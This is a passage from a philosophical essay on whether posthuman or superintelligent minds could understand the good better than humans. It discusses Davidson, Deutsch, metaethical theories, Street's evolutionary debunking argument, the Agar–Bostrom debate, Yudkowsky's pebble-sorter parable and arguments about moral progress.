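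Yampolskiy's argument from length is more useful. He describes an AI that decides whether to approve a loan by weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. If it lists all hundred with their weights, the applicant learns very little. If it mentions only the two most important, she can follow the explanation, but it is inaccurate because the other 98 also counted and might have changed the result. Similarly, a posthuman might have a million reasons for preferring one way of life to another, and humans might understand each reason but be unable to see how they add up.

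But his standard for comprehension is very high. He calls a decision incomprehensible if no human could *completely* understand a fully accurate explanation of it. By that standard, most bakers do not comprehend why bread rises. Someone who grasped the main reasons for a posthuman's preference might understand it well enough to come to share it.

### Recognising an alien scheme of concepts

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a completely alien way of thinking makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974), he holds that if we can translate what other speakers say, we share their scheme of concepts, so a completely alien scheme would need a language we could translate no significant part of. But it is unclear how we could tell that it was a language at all. To treat a noise as an assertion, we have to attribute particular beliefs and intentions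 to the speaker, and Davidson thinks we are unlikely to be able to do that without translating the noise.

He also argued from the nature of truth. An alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable, and he denied that we understand truth in a language independently of translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, on whose approach we give a theory of truth for French by stating in English when each French sentence is true. For example, "la neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. We could not write any of these statements for a language we could not translate.

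Perhaps an interpreter could tell us about goods that we cannot comprehend ourselves. Davidson considers speakers of Saturnian, which we can translate, who can translate Plutonian, which we cannot. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. The same doubt would arise about a slightly enhanced human who reported on the values of a much more capable mind, but the objection seems too hasty in her case. If she had often explained difficult things that we later came to understand, we would have some reason to believe her about the rest.

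Nagel uses his nine-year-olds to reply to Davidson. One of them could use Davidson's argument to conclude that no truth is beyond people like him, and he would be wrong. Edward thinks this shows only why it is natural to reject Davidson's conclusion, and he complains that Nagel never addresses the argument from Tarski. That complaint is fair, but anyone who accepts Davidson's argument still has to explain why it would mislead the nine-year-old but does not mislead us.

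Edward offers a different example. A child who knows how to play chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players tell her that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves, and show her on the board. She has every concept she needs, including king, move and checkmate, and she can follow simpler cases, but she will never be able to follow this one. So even if Davidson is right that our language can express every truth, there could be truths we could never understand.

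Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it counts mainly against the possibility of a posthuman whose thought has nothing in common with ours. Posthumans who began as humans, or whom humans built, could probably talk to us about many things. We could then identify gaps in our own understanding, because we would understand much of what surrounded those gaps.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the quantum theory of computation, argues that no mind could understand something that humans in principle could not. He was responding to Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in the discussion post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch answers that if human brains are only too slow or short of memory, computers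 can help, as pencil and paper already do. If the supposed limit is of some other kind, he thinks Rees is in effect claiming that the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

In the interview *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), the writer Sam Harris asked Deutsch why a superintelligent alien would be any more able to teach us than we are to teach quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch replied that there is only one kind of information processing. With the right program, enough memory and enough time, any general-purpose computer can do whatever any other can, and he counts the human brain as one. An alien could therefore be ahead of us only in speed, memory and what it already knew. If its explanation needed more memory than our brains have, we could eventually add more with implants.

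Deutsch's view of chimpanzees makes this less reassuring. He guesses that a chimpanzee's brain is large enough to hold the knowledge of how to learn a language, but that only surgery on a minute scale could put it there. If so, a brain can have adequate hardware and still be unable to reach an understanding by its own efforts. Deutsch believes that humans have already made the jump that chimpanzees have not. He may be right, but the universality of computation does not show that he is, because on his account the chimpanzee's hardware may also be adequate.

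Some readers of the discussion post also objected that computing something is not the same as understanding it. One said that with an infinite notebook and infinite time, he could probably calculate a certain gigantic number by hand but not make any sense of the result. Another said he could have taught his kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of logic, but the child would not have known why he was doing it. Deutsch's defenders can answer that humans can explain as well as calculate, and that better explanations would supply the missing understanding. That may be true, but it is a claim about human creativity, which Alan Turing's results about computers do not prove.

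Chomsky objects that "infinite" does not mean "limitless". English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is in Greek. Similarly, people could keep finding better explanations forever and never reach some truths. Something can also be beyond a mind's comprehension without being supernatural. McGinn's example is electrons, which monkeys cannot understand.

Deutsch has a good case against inferring human limits from animal limits. Unlike chickens, humans can write down what they learn and build machines to help them think, and they have been extending their memories for thousands of years. But what humans can do in principle may be far from what any of them will do. If an explanation had ten billion steps, someone who took one step every second without sleeping would need more than 300 years to finish it.

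### From universal explainers to moral truth

The essay *Escape From Brain Prison II* combines Deutsch's claim with moral realism. Together, they suggest an argument that no good is permanently beyond human comprehension.

1. Humans can understand anything that any mind can understand.
2. Moral realism is true, and some moral truths are about the good.
3. Some possible mind could understand these truths.
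4. So humans could understand them too.

The first step is plausible only if it allows humans unlimited time and memory, and perhaps surgery. Moral realism, which many philosophers reject, also gives little reason to expect that humans can grasp moral truths. If those truths do not depend on what humans think, human minds may be unable to grasp them. Someone who believes that the good is whatever humans would value after enough reflection has a better reason to expect humans to find it.

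The third step fits Deutsch's view that morality is a kind of knowledge. He told Harris that people start with inborn desires and aversions and improve on them by correcting errors, so that fear of heights can turn into a love of parachuting. Explanation clearly helps with some moral questions, but it may not be enough for a mind to understand every good. The parachutist, for example, probably learned what was good about parachuting by jumping.

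Even if every step of the argument is sound, posthumans might understand the good far better than humans, who could catch up only in principle. The argument also doesn't establish how a mind that understood the good would behave, and Deutsch granted to Harris that nothing fundamental prevents people from building an AI with terrible aims.

### Four limits and what could lift them

People who say that a good is beyond human comprehension may mean any of four things. Human minds may be unable, even in principle, to grasp it. The reasons for its value may be too long or complex for humans to take in. Understanding it may require a concept that humans do not have yet, or an experience that they cannot have.

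| Limit | Writing and tools | Teaching | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed in principle | No | No | Perhaps, by producing a different type of mind |
| Too long or complex | Often | Partly, by simplifying | Yes, up to a new limit |
| Concept lacking so far | Partly | Yes | Not necessary |
| Experience out of reach | No | No | Perhaps, by adding a sense |

Whether enhancement can overcome closure for humans depends partly on who counts as human. Edward reads Nagel's "us" as excluding anyone with dramatically superior faculties, so a person who gained them would no longer be one of us, though this probably wouldn't trouble Bostrom.

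Tools help with complexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. A diagram may improve someone's understanding of an argument by letting her see how its parts fit together. A computer may check an argument that nobody could survey, so she learns that it is sound without seeing why.

The most hopeful case is one in which humans fail to understand a good because they lack a concept for it. In the early 1970s, many women knew that something was wrong with how their bosses treated them but had no name for it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes how women in the United States compared their experiences and came up with the term "sexual harassment". Other people could then learn the concept quickly. Some posthuman concepts of the good might be as easy to teach.

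Experience is different, as the woman with the new hearing aid found. Nagel's best-known example is what it is like for a bat to find its way by listening for echoes, and McGinn adds that a man born blind cannot grasp the concept of a visual experience of red.

The philosopher L. A. Paul applied this to decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say it is marvellous, but they cannot convey what it is like. Becoming a vampire would also change what one cares about, as having a first child often does. Paul argues that people cannot make such a choice in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how good it would be for them. They can ask those who have changed, but a vampire's enthusiasm might only reflect preferences acquired by becoming one. A posthuman's praise of some new experience would raise the same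 doubt.

The argument that posthumans may understand the good far better than humans does not depend on closure, the idea that humans cannot grasp some goods even in principle, because complexity alone could give posthumans a large lead. Closure matters to the claim that humans stand to posthumans as crickets stand to humans, with no prospect of catching up, and it is the limit with the least evidence. There is much better evidence for limits of experience, because humans already differ from one another in what they can experience. But a blind woman can know that sunsets are beautiful and that her husband is right to climb a hill to see one. And a bat knows what echolocation is like without being any cleverer than a human. If posthumans understood some goods better for that sort of reason, it would be mainly because they had different senses, not because they were more intelligent.

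## What "better understanding" means on different accounts of the good

Suppose a posthuman tells a retired teacher that her friendships matter much less than she thinks, and that she would do better to spend her evenings alone with difficult music. She can understand the advice, because it concerns goods she already knows. But it is less obvious what would make the advice true, what the posthuman could know that she doesn't, and why she should care. The answers depend on what makes anything good.

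### Truths that depend on nobody's attitudes

Robust moral realists think that what is good does not depend on anyone's attitudes, even those people would have after ideal reflection. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives the example that Hitler was morally depraved. This claim depends on his attitudes in one way, since it would be false if he had valued peace and human rights. But given what he did value, realists think the claim is true whatever stance he or anyone else takes towards it.

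If realism is true, the teacher could be wrong about friendship even if every human still valued it after endless reflection. The posthuman might know of goods that humans have missed, or know how much the familiar ones matter. If its judgment were correct, it would apply to the teacher whether or not she ever agreed. But the posthuman could also be wrong, because its attitudes, like those of humans, don't make anything good.

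Realists differ on how a mind could discover such truths. Naturalists think that goodness is a natural property, or consists of natural properties, much as water is H₂O, and that it has effects in the world. If they are right, a posthuman could investigate goodness roughly as a chemist investigates water. Non-naturalists think that facts about value can't be reduced to natural facts and cause nothing. Many of them compare moral knowledge to mathematical knowledge, which people gain by thinking. A posthuman might be very good at this kind of thinking, but no experiment could settle a disagreement between two posthumans.

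### What we would want under ideal conditions

Roderick Firth gave a well-known version of the ideal-observer account in 1952. His ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. A posthuman might come closer than any human to knowing all these facts, but it might not be normal in other respects. If it had no use for company, its low opinion of friendship might come from its own make-up rather than from anything it had understood.

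Dispositional accounts define value by our own responses rather than an impartial judge's. Lewis (1999) argues in *Dispositional theories of value* that something of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To value something, in his sense, is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes she didn't does not value smoking.

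If this is right, the posthuman has to be an expert on the teacher, and what it enjoys itself is irrelevant. It could know that she would want to want solitude if she were fully acquainted with it, as a friend sometimes knows that someone will love a city she has never visited. A correct verdict would have some power to motivate her, because it would be about what she herself is disposed to want to want. Lewis calls his theory internalist because it connects value with motivation in this way.

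Bostrom relied on this theory when he suggested that some posthuman goods may already be human values. If so, favouring human beings could mean helping them realise ideals that they cannot realise with their present biology.

This shows how a posthuman good *could* be a human value, but it gives no reason to think that any particular posthuman good is one. Choosing the idealised judge is also a problem, because if the teacher became perfectly acquainted with posthuman life, she might change so much that her new wants would be no guide to her present ones.

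Lewis's formula also depends on who "we" are. He thought that someone who calls a thing a value makes several claims at once, ranging from "all mankind is disposed to value it" to "I am disposed to value it", and then sees which of them he can defend. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes the recurring problem of what dispositional theories like Lewis's should say if our responses fail to converge. The responses of humans and posthumans might differ more than those of any two humans. "Solitude is a value" could then be true when a posthuman says it and false when a human does, and neither would understand the good better than the other.

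Even a complete theory of value like Lewis's would leave questions about what is right. Smith (1989) proposed a dispositional theory of rightness and thought it was best seen as derived partly from such a theory of value.

### What survives our own scrutiny

Constructivists think that truths about value depend on what follows from a valuing creature's own point of view. On one such view, which Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge that she has it after testing her evaluative judgements against one another and against the facts until they fitted together. This state is called reflective equilibrium. A man who thinks he has reason to treat outsiders worse is mistaken if this opinion would not survive the test.

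The posthuman could carry out the test for the teacher much more thoroughly than she could herself. It might point out that she values honesty above almost everything but maintains two of her friendships by flattery. That would be a discovery, and she would have reason to act on it. But the conclusion has to follow from values she holds. A posthuman that started from different values might reach the opposite conclusion about its own life, and both conclusions could be correct.

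The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims only to make others suffer. If coherence is all that matters, this Caligula makes no mistake, and neither would a posthuman with the same aim. Constructivists who follow Immanuel Kant, such as Christine Korsgaard, try to avoid this unpleasant conclusion by arguing that everyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing other people. If they are right, a posthuman could find commitments that all agents share, and its verdict could bind both the teacher and Caligula.

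### Expressing an attitude

Gibbard and Simon Blackburn are expressivists, who start from what people are doing when they call something good. They think the teacher who calls friendship good is mainly expressing an attitude of approval or, in Gibbard's later work, a plan for how to live, rather than describing friendship. Street quotes Gibbard as saying that the biological function of such judgements is "to govern our actions, beliefs, and emotions".

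Blackburn argues that one person can understand the good better than another even if moral judgments express attitudes, which don't describe anything, because people also have attitudes towards ways of forming attitudes. Suppose a man who has always eaten pork visits a slaughterhouse and comes to disapprove of the trade. He may regard this as an improvement because he admires people who face the facts. He would not regard it as an improvement if a blow to the head had changed his mind. When he says he might still be wrong about something, he means that some further improvement of this kind could change his mind.

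According to expressivists, someone who says that a posthuman understands the good better is expressing approval of how it forms its attitudes. They might approve because it knows more or can better imagine other creatures' lives. Someone who admires these qualities can take the posthuman's verdict seriously, but there is no neutral standpoint from which to establish that the qualities make it wiser.

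*Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error* (2007), by Andy Egan, raises a difficulty for Blackburn's quasi-realism. Someone's attitudes might be so badly flawed that no change she would recognise as an improvement could correct them. A person can think this about others, but on Blackburn's account she cannot think it about herself, because to think she is wrong is to think that some improvement would change her mind. If humans understand the good as poorly as crickets do, their mistakes might be of this kind.

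### Nothing to understand

J. L. Mackie's error theory, set out in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), holds that people who make moral claims mean to report objective values, and that no such values exist. If the theory applies to the good as well as to morality in a narrow sense, the posthuman would be right to tell the teacher that friendship is not good for its own sake, but wrong to recommend the music as something better.

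If nothing is good, premise (1), that humans understand what is worth pursuing far better than goldfish do, would also need rewording. Humans would know no more than goldfish about which things are good, although unlike goldfish they could find out that nothing is. A posthuman might still know better than people do what people want and how they can get it. That knowledge could be very useful, but ignoring it would not be a mistake about value.

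### Correct heaps of pebbles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that "good" refers to a fixed standard that human values pick out. The standard would not change if people came to value other things. An alien mind could therefore know a great deal about the good without caring about it.

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a parable about a species that cares above all about sorting pebbles into correct heaps but cannot say what makes a heap correct. They accept heaps of 23 and 29. Three thousand years ago a leader declared that 91 was correct, and educated opinion took centuries to turn against him. Two countries went to war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, and the side that favoured 1,957 reluctantly gave way.

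The reader can see that the correct heaps are the prime numbers, though nobody in the story describes them that way. The philosopher's argument was good because 1,957 is 19 times 103, and so not prime. Nor is 91, which is 7 times 13.

The pebble-sorters then start to build AI. Most of them are sure that a superintelligence would immediately see which heaps were correct. Even if someone had designed it to make heaps of 91, they think it would notice the error and rewrite its own goal. They conclude that "smarter minds equal smarter heaps" because their nearest relatives make only heaps of two or three, and occasionally a foolish nine, while fish make no heaps at all.

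This is very close to the argument from crickets and goldfish. The pebble-sorters are right that a superintelligence could tell them which large heaps are correct, since it could test for primes far better than they can. But they wrongly assume that it would care. It might understand primes perfectly and still make heaps of 91, which is not a prime number.

One commenter on the parable objected that an AI would easily work out the rule, so its builders would only need to tell it to make "correct" heaps. That would help if they could get the AI to use the word as they do, but knowing the rule would not by itself make the AI follow it. A realist may object instead that a creature with no interest in pebbles has no reason to want a prime number of them, whereas everyone has a reason to prevent pain. The parable does not refute this. It shows only that a standard does not necessarily apply to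 every mind just because smarter creatures are better at meeting it, since their success is weak evidence that it does.

| Account | What makes something good | What a superior mind could know | Whether its verdict binds humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust realism | Facts that hold whatever anyone's attitudes are | Goods that humans have missed or misjudged | Yes, if it is true |
| Ideal observer | An ideal judge would value it | What that judge would value | If it matches the ideal judge's verdict |
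| Dispositional (Lewis) | We would want to want it under ideal conditions | What humans would want to want | If it is right about human dispositions |
| Constructivism (Street) | It survives scrutiny by one's own values | Where a person's values lead | If it follows from her values |
| Expressivism | Calling it good expresses an attitude or plan | Facts and viewpoints that could improve our attitudes | If we endorse how the mind reached it |
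| Error theory | Nothing does | That nothing is good | No |
| Yudkowsky | It meets the standard human values pick out | What the standard implies in hard cases | If it is right about that standard |

### The evolutionary argument against realism

Realism most readily allows that posthumans could be right about the good where all humans are wrong. It also makes it hard to explain how anyone could know the good, and Street developed this difficulty into one of the best-known arguments against realism.

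The argument begins with natural selection. Creatures that ran off cliffs because they saw danger to their lives as a reason to act, or attacked their young because they saw kinship as a reason for harm, would leave few descendants. Street lists six judgements that people accept very widely, including that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we have reason to repay those who treat us well. She then reverses each one to get judgements that hardly anyone accepts, such as that altruists deserve punishment. This pattern is what we would expect if selection had strongly influenced what people value.

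The influence was indirect. A bird may feel a pull towards feeding its chicks without making any judgement about it, and Street thinks selection shaped basic tendencies of this sort long before anyone could put reasons into words. People can reject such a tendency when they notice it in themselves. But if humans had evolved like lions, with males that kill other males' cubs and females that then accept the killers as mates, their considered views about infanticide would probably be different too. (Darwin's hive-bees illustrate the same point.)

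Realists have to say how this influence relates to the independent truths they believe in. One option is to say there is no relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. If there is no relation, it is much more likely that most of our judgements about value are mistaken.

A realist may reply that people can correct for selection's influence on their values by reflecting. Street answers that we can assess a judgement about value only by relying on other judgements about value. If selection distorted nearly all of them, we would be using distorted judgements to assess each other.

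The other option, which Street calls the tracking account, is that selection favoured ancestors who could see what was truly valuable. She compares it with a rival, on which judgements about value spread because they linked situations to useful responses, as a reflex pulls a hand from a hot surface. Parents who thought they should look after their children raised more of them, and would have done so whether or not the thought was true. She argues that the rival is simpler and clearer, and better explains why people make these judgements and not others.

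Pain seems a promising case for realists, since it is hard to believe that its badness depends on anyone's opinion. Street asks what they mean by pain. If it is a sensation that need not bother the creature that has it, realists must explain why its supposed badness coincides with what evolution would lead us to believe. But if pain is by definition a sensation that the creature takes, without reflection, as something to avoid, its badness depends partly on an attitude. A realist could accept this, because a burned cricket's pain might depend on the cricket's dislike of it and still be bad whatever anyone judges about it.

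### How realists reply

Several realists think the argument fails. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account, arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. If he is right, realists can hold that evolution gave people some insight into value. They would still have to show that tracking explains people's judgements at least as well as Street's simpler account.

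Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, supposes first that a normative claim is true and then that it is false. In each case he finds that realists can defend one side of the dilemma, so he concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to their existing worries about moral knowledge.

If pain is bad, for example, evolution gave people a true belief by making them dislike it, even though the belief spread for reasons other than its truth. If pain is not bad, people are badly wrong about value, but realists always had to admit that they might be. Critics object that this reply relies on the judgements that are in doubt. It does, but we face the same circularity when we use our eyes to check whether they are reliable.

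Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend a narrower set of judgements. They argue that natural selection can explain why people favour themselves and their families, but not why some conclude on reflection that a stranger's good matters as much as their own. If they are right, the evolutionary argument might discredit partiality but not impartial benevolence. However, impartial benevolence may result from combining evolved sympathy with a general liking for consistency.

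*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response to Street's argument, which is that it would undermine too much. Evolution shaped our judgements about what to believe as well as what to do. If the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it should also refute realism about reasons for belief, and it is very hard to accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street thinks the argument does extend to reasons for belief, so the objection will persuade only people who find that result absurd. Ordinary factual beliefs are less vulnerable to the argument, because a creature with false beliefs about its surroundings, such as where a cliff edge is, would be less likely to survive.

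### Whether posthumans would escape the problem

Street gives a reason to doubt that a mind with a different origin would understand the good better, even if evolution has distorted human ideas of it. She says that her dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian" and that any kind of cause could give rise to it, provided that the cause has extensively influenced judgements about value and that the best scientific explanation of this influence does not refer to independent truths about value.

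Both conditions could easily hold for a posthuman. An enhanced human would start from evolved human values, and an alien would have an evolutionary history of its own. Developers train language models on text that people wrote, then adjust them with feedback from people or from other models. If such a model condemns cruelty, we can explain this by the text and the feedback, without supposing that cruelty is wrong independently of what anyone thinks. The model would inherit some of the human distortions and might pick up others from its training.

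More intelligence would not obviously help. It would let a posthuman find inconsistencies that humans miss, but on Street's argument a perfectly consistent set of values could still be far from the truth. Agreement between minds with very different histories would be better evidence, though its strength would depend largely on what they agreed about. Any social species might evolve to return favours, so it would not be surprising if humans and aliens both approved of doing so. Agreement on something that had been of no use to either would be more striking.

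If the argument works, it undermines posthuman judgement as well as human judgement, and realists have little reason to trust a posthuman's account of the good, whatever else the posthuman has achieved. Anti-realists such as Street avoid the problem because they think valuing came before value. On her view, nothing was valuable before life began, and creatures that valued certain things tended to survive. A posthuman could still understand the good better than humans do, but much of what it understood would be about the creatures that do the valuing.

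### Goods that may be no goods for us

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who has written several books on human enhancement, accepts that posthuman lives could be good for posthumans. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (Agar, 2014), he says that there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but that his own values make it a mistake for him to become either. He cares about Jane Austen's novels because of what he learns from them about human beings, and he cares about the distinctively human ways he relates to the people closest to him. He would expect to lose such things if he became posthuman.

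In *Humanity's End*, which Bronstein (2010) reviews in *Book review*, Agar objects that we have no evidence that posthumans would share our values. He asks what basis Bostrom had for expecting posthumans to go on enjoying chess and quantum physics. Bronstein sides with Agar, and remarks that few humans share chimpanzees' great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair.

A person's values can change without any loss of memory. A review of Agar's later book *Truly Human Enhancement* describes his example from the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people while they sleep. In Agar's account, the victims keep all their personal memories but acquire the aliens' values. A new posthuman's low opinion of her old friendships might also be a product of the change, like the enthusiasm of Paul's vampires.

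Agar also considers who has the authority to judge a life. Responsible parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, even if he argues well for it, because his adult self will be better informed and would probably regret it. Agar thinks the adult self's authority depends on the child growing up, so adults who don't expect to be radically enhanced can reject the opinion of an enhanced judge who dismisses their love for a spouse.

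What suits a posthuman may not suit a human. But it would be odd if people could escape criticism just by deciding not to change. A man who has resolved never to learn to read is still missing something, and his friends who read may know this better than he does. The important question is whether novels would be good for him, and his friends' greater knowledge can bear on that even if he never reads one.

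Agar argued in a 2007 article that dogs have a much better sense of smell than humans, but nobody thinks humans should therefore adopt some of their values. He saw no more reason to adopt the values of posthumans with superior intellects or senses. In *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (Hughes and Bostrom, 2007), Bostrom agrees that a thing is not valuable just because some possible posthuman would value it, and adds that posthumans may be mistaken about values. Even if values are objective, he argues, there may be no reason to defer to a clever posthuman who is corrupt or lacks a specific sensitivity to value. If values are subjective, there is even less reason, because the posthuman's values might not be ours.

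Bostrom claims instead that people who examine their own values will find some that only posthuman capacities could fully realise. His main example is health. Agar himself counts eliminating horrible diseases as a universal value. Bostrom replies that avoiding them is still desirable at seventy, and that if nobody died of disease, life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years.

The example of health is a good reply to anyone who thinks human values could never favour becoming posthuman. But it does little to support (5), the conclusion that posthumans may understand the good far better than humans do, because health is a good that humans already understand. A thousand years of it would require better medicine, not a better understanding of why health is worth having. Bostrom also suggests that we may have values we cannot yet fathom, which would support (5), but he gives no comparable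 example of one.

### The need for a universal standard

Vaccari thinks that to argue posthuman life would be better, Bostrom needs values that humans and posthumans share, and some assurance that those values are legitimate for everyone. He finds four possible foundations for such values in Bostrom's writings and rejects them all.

One foundation is a comparison of possible lives. A person who reaches eighty after a life of love and achievement has plainly had a better life than someone who died in pain at fifteen after years of poverty. Vaccari replies that such easy cases don't tell us how to rank lives that are several generations of enhancement away. Another foundation is the intrinsic value of capacities such as memory and intelligence. Vaccari doubts that having more of a good thing is always better, and borrows an example from the philosopher Allen Buchanan and his co-authors. Cynthia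 is highly empathetic and could have been a kind social worker, but she uses her gift to sell non-existent properties to retired people.

Bostrom also appeals to values that most people share. Vaccari doubts that there are enough such values. He observes that the people Bostrom calls "we" read newspapers, file taxes and know the age of the universe, which is true of only a small part of humanity. He also cites work suggesting that transhumanism has had a mostly negative or indifferent reception in Japan and other Asian countries because its values are Western.

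The last foundation combines Lewis's theory with Bostrom's picture of a large space of possible ways of life, of which human life occupies a small region. Vaccari objects that a larger region is not automatically a better one. Gills or wings would give people access to a new part of the space, but Bostrom's picture gives no reason to prefer either to what we have. Different creatures might live in different worlds of experience, none wider or better than the others. He adds that asking people to pursue values they cannot grasp treats an unknown as a reason, and he thinks an unknown can never be a reason.

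That last claim is too strong. A student can have good reason to take a course without knowing what she will learn, if people she trusts found it worthwhile. Vaccari himself accepts that someone could sensibly try kite-surfing without knowing what it is like, provided they can describe reasons for doing so. We need some evidence that the unknown thing is good.

The objection about universality is stronger, though it doesn't affect all of Bostrom's claims. Without a standard that covers everyone, Bostrom could still say that becoming posthuman would be good for many people, given their own values. But the claim that posthumans understand *the* good better needs a common standard. Realism would supply one, but realists would have to answer Street. Shared human dispositions might supply one for humans, but they would not show that human and posthuman goods belong on the same scale.

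### Whether endorsement makes a thing good

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Later philosophers ask the same about God and the good. In 2026 the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick asked the question about AI in The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*. He was responding to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and to a founder of AGI House, a group home for software developers, who had said AI "displaces God".

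Religious believers can answer that the question presents a false choice, because God and goodness are inseparable. Kaebnick points out that nobody can say this about AI. We can easily imagine an AI choosing something bad, and its choice would not make that thing good. He thinks that people who welcome whatever AI brings, because it is bound to be great, have slipped into assuming that an AI's choice does make things good.

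A superior mind's endorsement could still be *evidence* that something was good. A wine expert's praise is a reason to expect a wine to be good, but the wine was good before she tasted it. Such evidence is only as strong as our grounds for trusting the expert. The claim that posthumans understand the good better requires only that their endorsement be evidence of this kind.

Some of the accounts in the table do make goodness depend on someone's endorsement. On an ideal-observer account, a thing is good because the ideal judge would value it. But that judge is ideal by definition, and a posthuman is not ideal just because it is far more intelligent than we are. On a constructivist account, a posthuman's values could help make solitude good for the posthuman but not for the retired teacher, because what is good for her depends on her own values.

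A sufficiently powerful mind might try to make its verdict true by changing the teacher. If it altered all humans until they wanted to want solitude, a simple dispositional theory would count solitude among their values. Lewis denies that his own theory quite has this result, but he admits that it "comes too close for comfort". On Yudkowsky's view, the alteration would not make solitude any better, and the teacher's friendships would be as good as before, even if she no longer cared about them.

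## Whether moral understanding keeps improving over long periods

People who expect posthumans to understand the good better than humans do can point to history as well as to animals. Slavery, judicial torture and wars of conquest once had respectable defenders nearly everywhere, and now have very few. If moral understanding has improved this much in a few thousand years, it might improve much more over the next million years.

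This argument fits the goldfish comparison less well than it seems to. Human brains have hardly changed since the Athenians kept slaves, so greater mental capacity cannot explain why people now condemn slavery. Argument, experience or social conditions must have made the difference. That suggests there is more to learn, but that humans might learn it without becoming posthuman.

### A young subject

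The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a hopeful version of the argument on the last page of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He observes that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, while the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If this possible history were a day, what has happened so far would have taken a fraction of a second. He thinks progress could be greatest in non-religious ethics, which he considers the least advanced of the arts and sciences. He argues that belief in God prevented people from developing moral reasoning freely, and that open disbelief by a majority is very recent. Since nobody can yet predict whether everyone will come to agree about ethics, as in mathematics, he concludes that it is "not irrational to have high hopes".

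The philosopher Brian Leiter doubts that secular moral theory is young. In *Is “Secular Moral Theory” Really Relatively Young?* (2009), he points out that an introductory ethics course may well start with Aristotle, while no physics course starts with Aristotle's physics. Even the modern part of secular ethics goes back about 250 years, while secular biology has had only about 150 and seems to have achieved much more.

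Some philosophers who replied to Leiter defended Parfit. Bill Edmundson argued that ethics had to wait for biology, because moral theorists could not generally do without God until scientists could explain where humans came from. Another reader thought the real novelty was that philosophers, since the late twentieth century, have relied more on testing principles against judgements about particular cases and less on claims that the principles are self-evident. Both replies have some force, but age alone is a poor guide to a subject's prospects. As one sceptical reader noted, genome sequencing is far younger than ethics and has made rapid progress.

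Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, questions whether people agree about morality more than they used to. Almost everyone now thinks slavery is wrong, but people in the ancient world agreed just as widely that it was justifiable. Rosen thinks this change is a huge moral improvement but not an increase in agreement. He also doubts that religion hindered moral understanding, since mainstream Western Christianity has held that people can use reason to recognise the same good that God commands.

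Parfit later argued in *On What Matters* that Kantians and utilitarians are "climbing the same mountain" by different routes. Gibbard, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, wrote that a mature ethics might take generations to formulate.

### Reasoning and the widening circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer explains how moral progress could happen. Evolution gave humans some concern for their relatives and for people who return favours. But people who live in groups also have to justify their conduct to one another with reasons that others can accept, which means treating their own interests as no more important than those of other members. Sooner or later someone asks why only members count, since from an impartial point of view my group is one among many, just as I am one person among many. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because people who start reasoning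 may end up further from their starting point than they intended.

One of Singer's examples is a Greek epitaph from the fifth century BCE. It praises a soldier for killing seven men with his spear and says that he brought sorrow to nobody on earth, evidently not counting the dead men's families. Plato extended moral concern a little further when he urged Greeks at war not to enslave other Greeks or burn their houses, though he allowed them to do both to foreigners. Later reformers included all of humanity, and Singer thinks the same reasoning extends to animals that can suffer.

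If Singer is right, a better reasoner might go further up the escalator. But logic does not require every step. A tribalist could hold that everyone ought to favour their own tribe. This rule is consistent and applies equally to all tribes, so he can reject Singer's conclusion without contradicting himself. To persuade him, Singer must also claim that tribal membership cannot matter in itself. Many people find that obvious on reflection, but it is a moral judgement, not a rule of logic.

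### The spread of liberal values

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that history provides evidence for moral realism. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. Nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in this sense, but most societies in history were not. In the Middle Ages, people could be executed for stealing cabbages. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half are now. Slavery has also become illegal everywhere.

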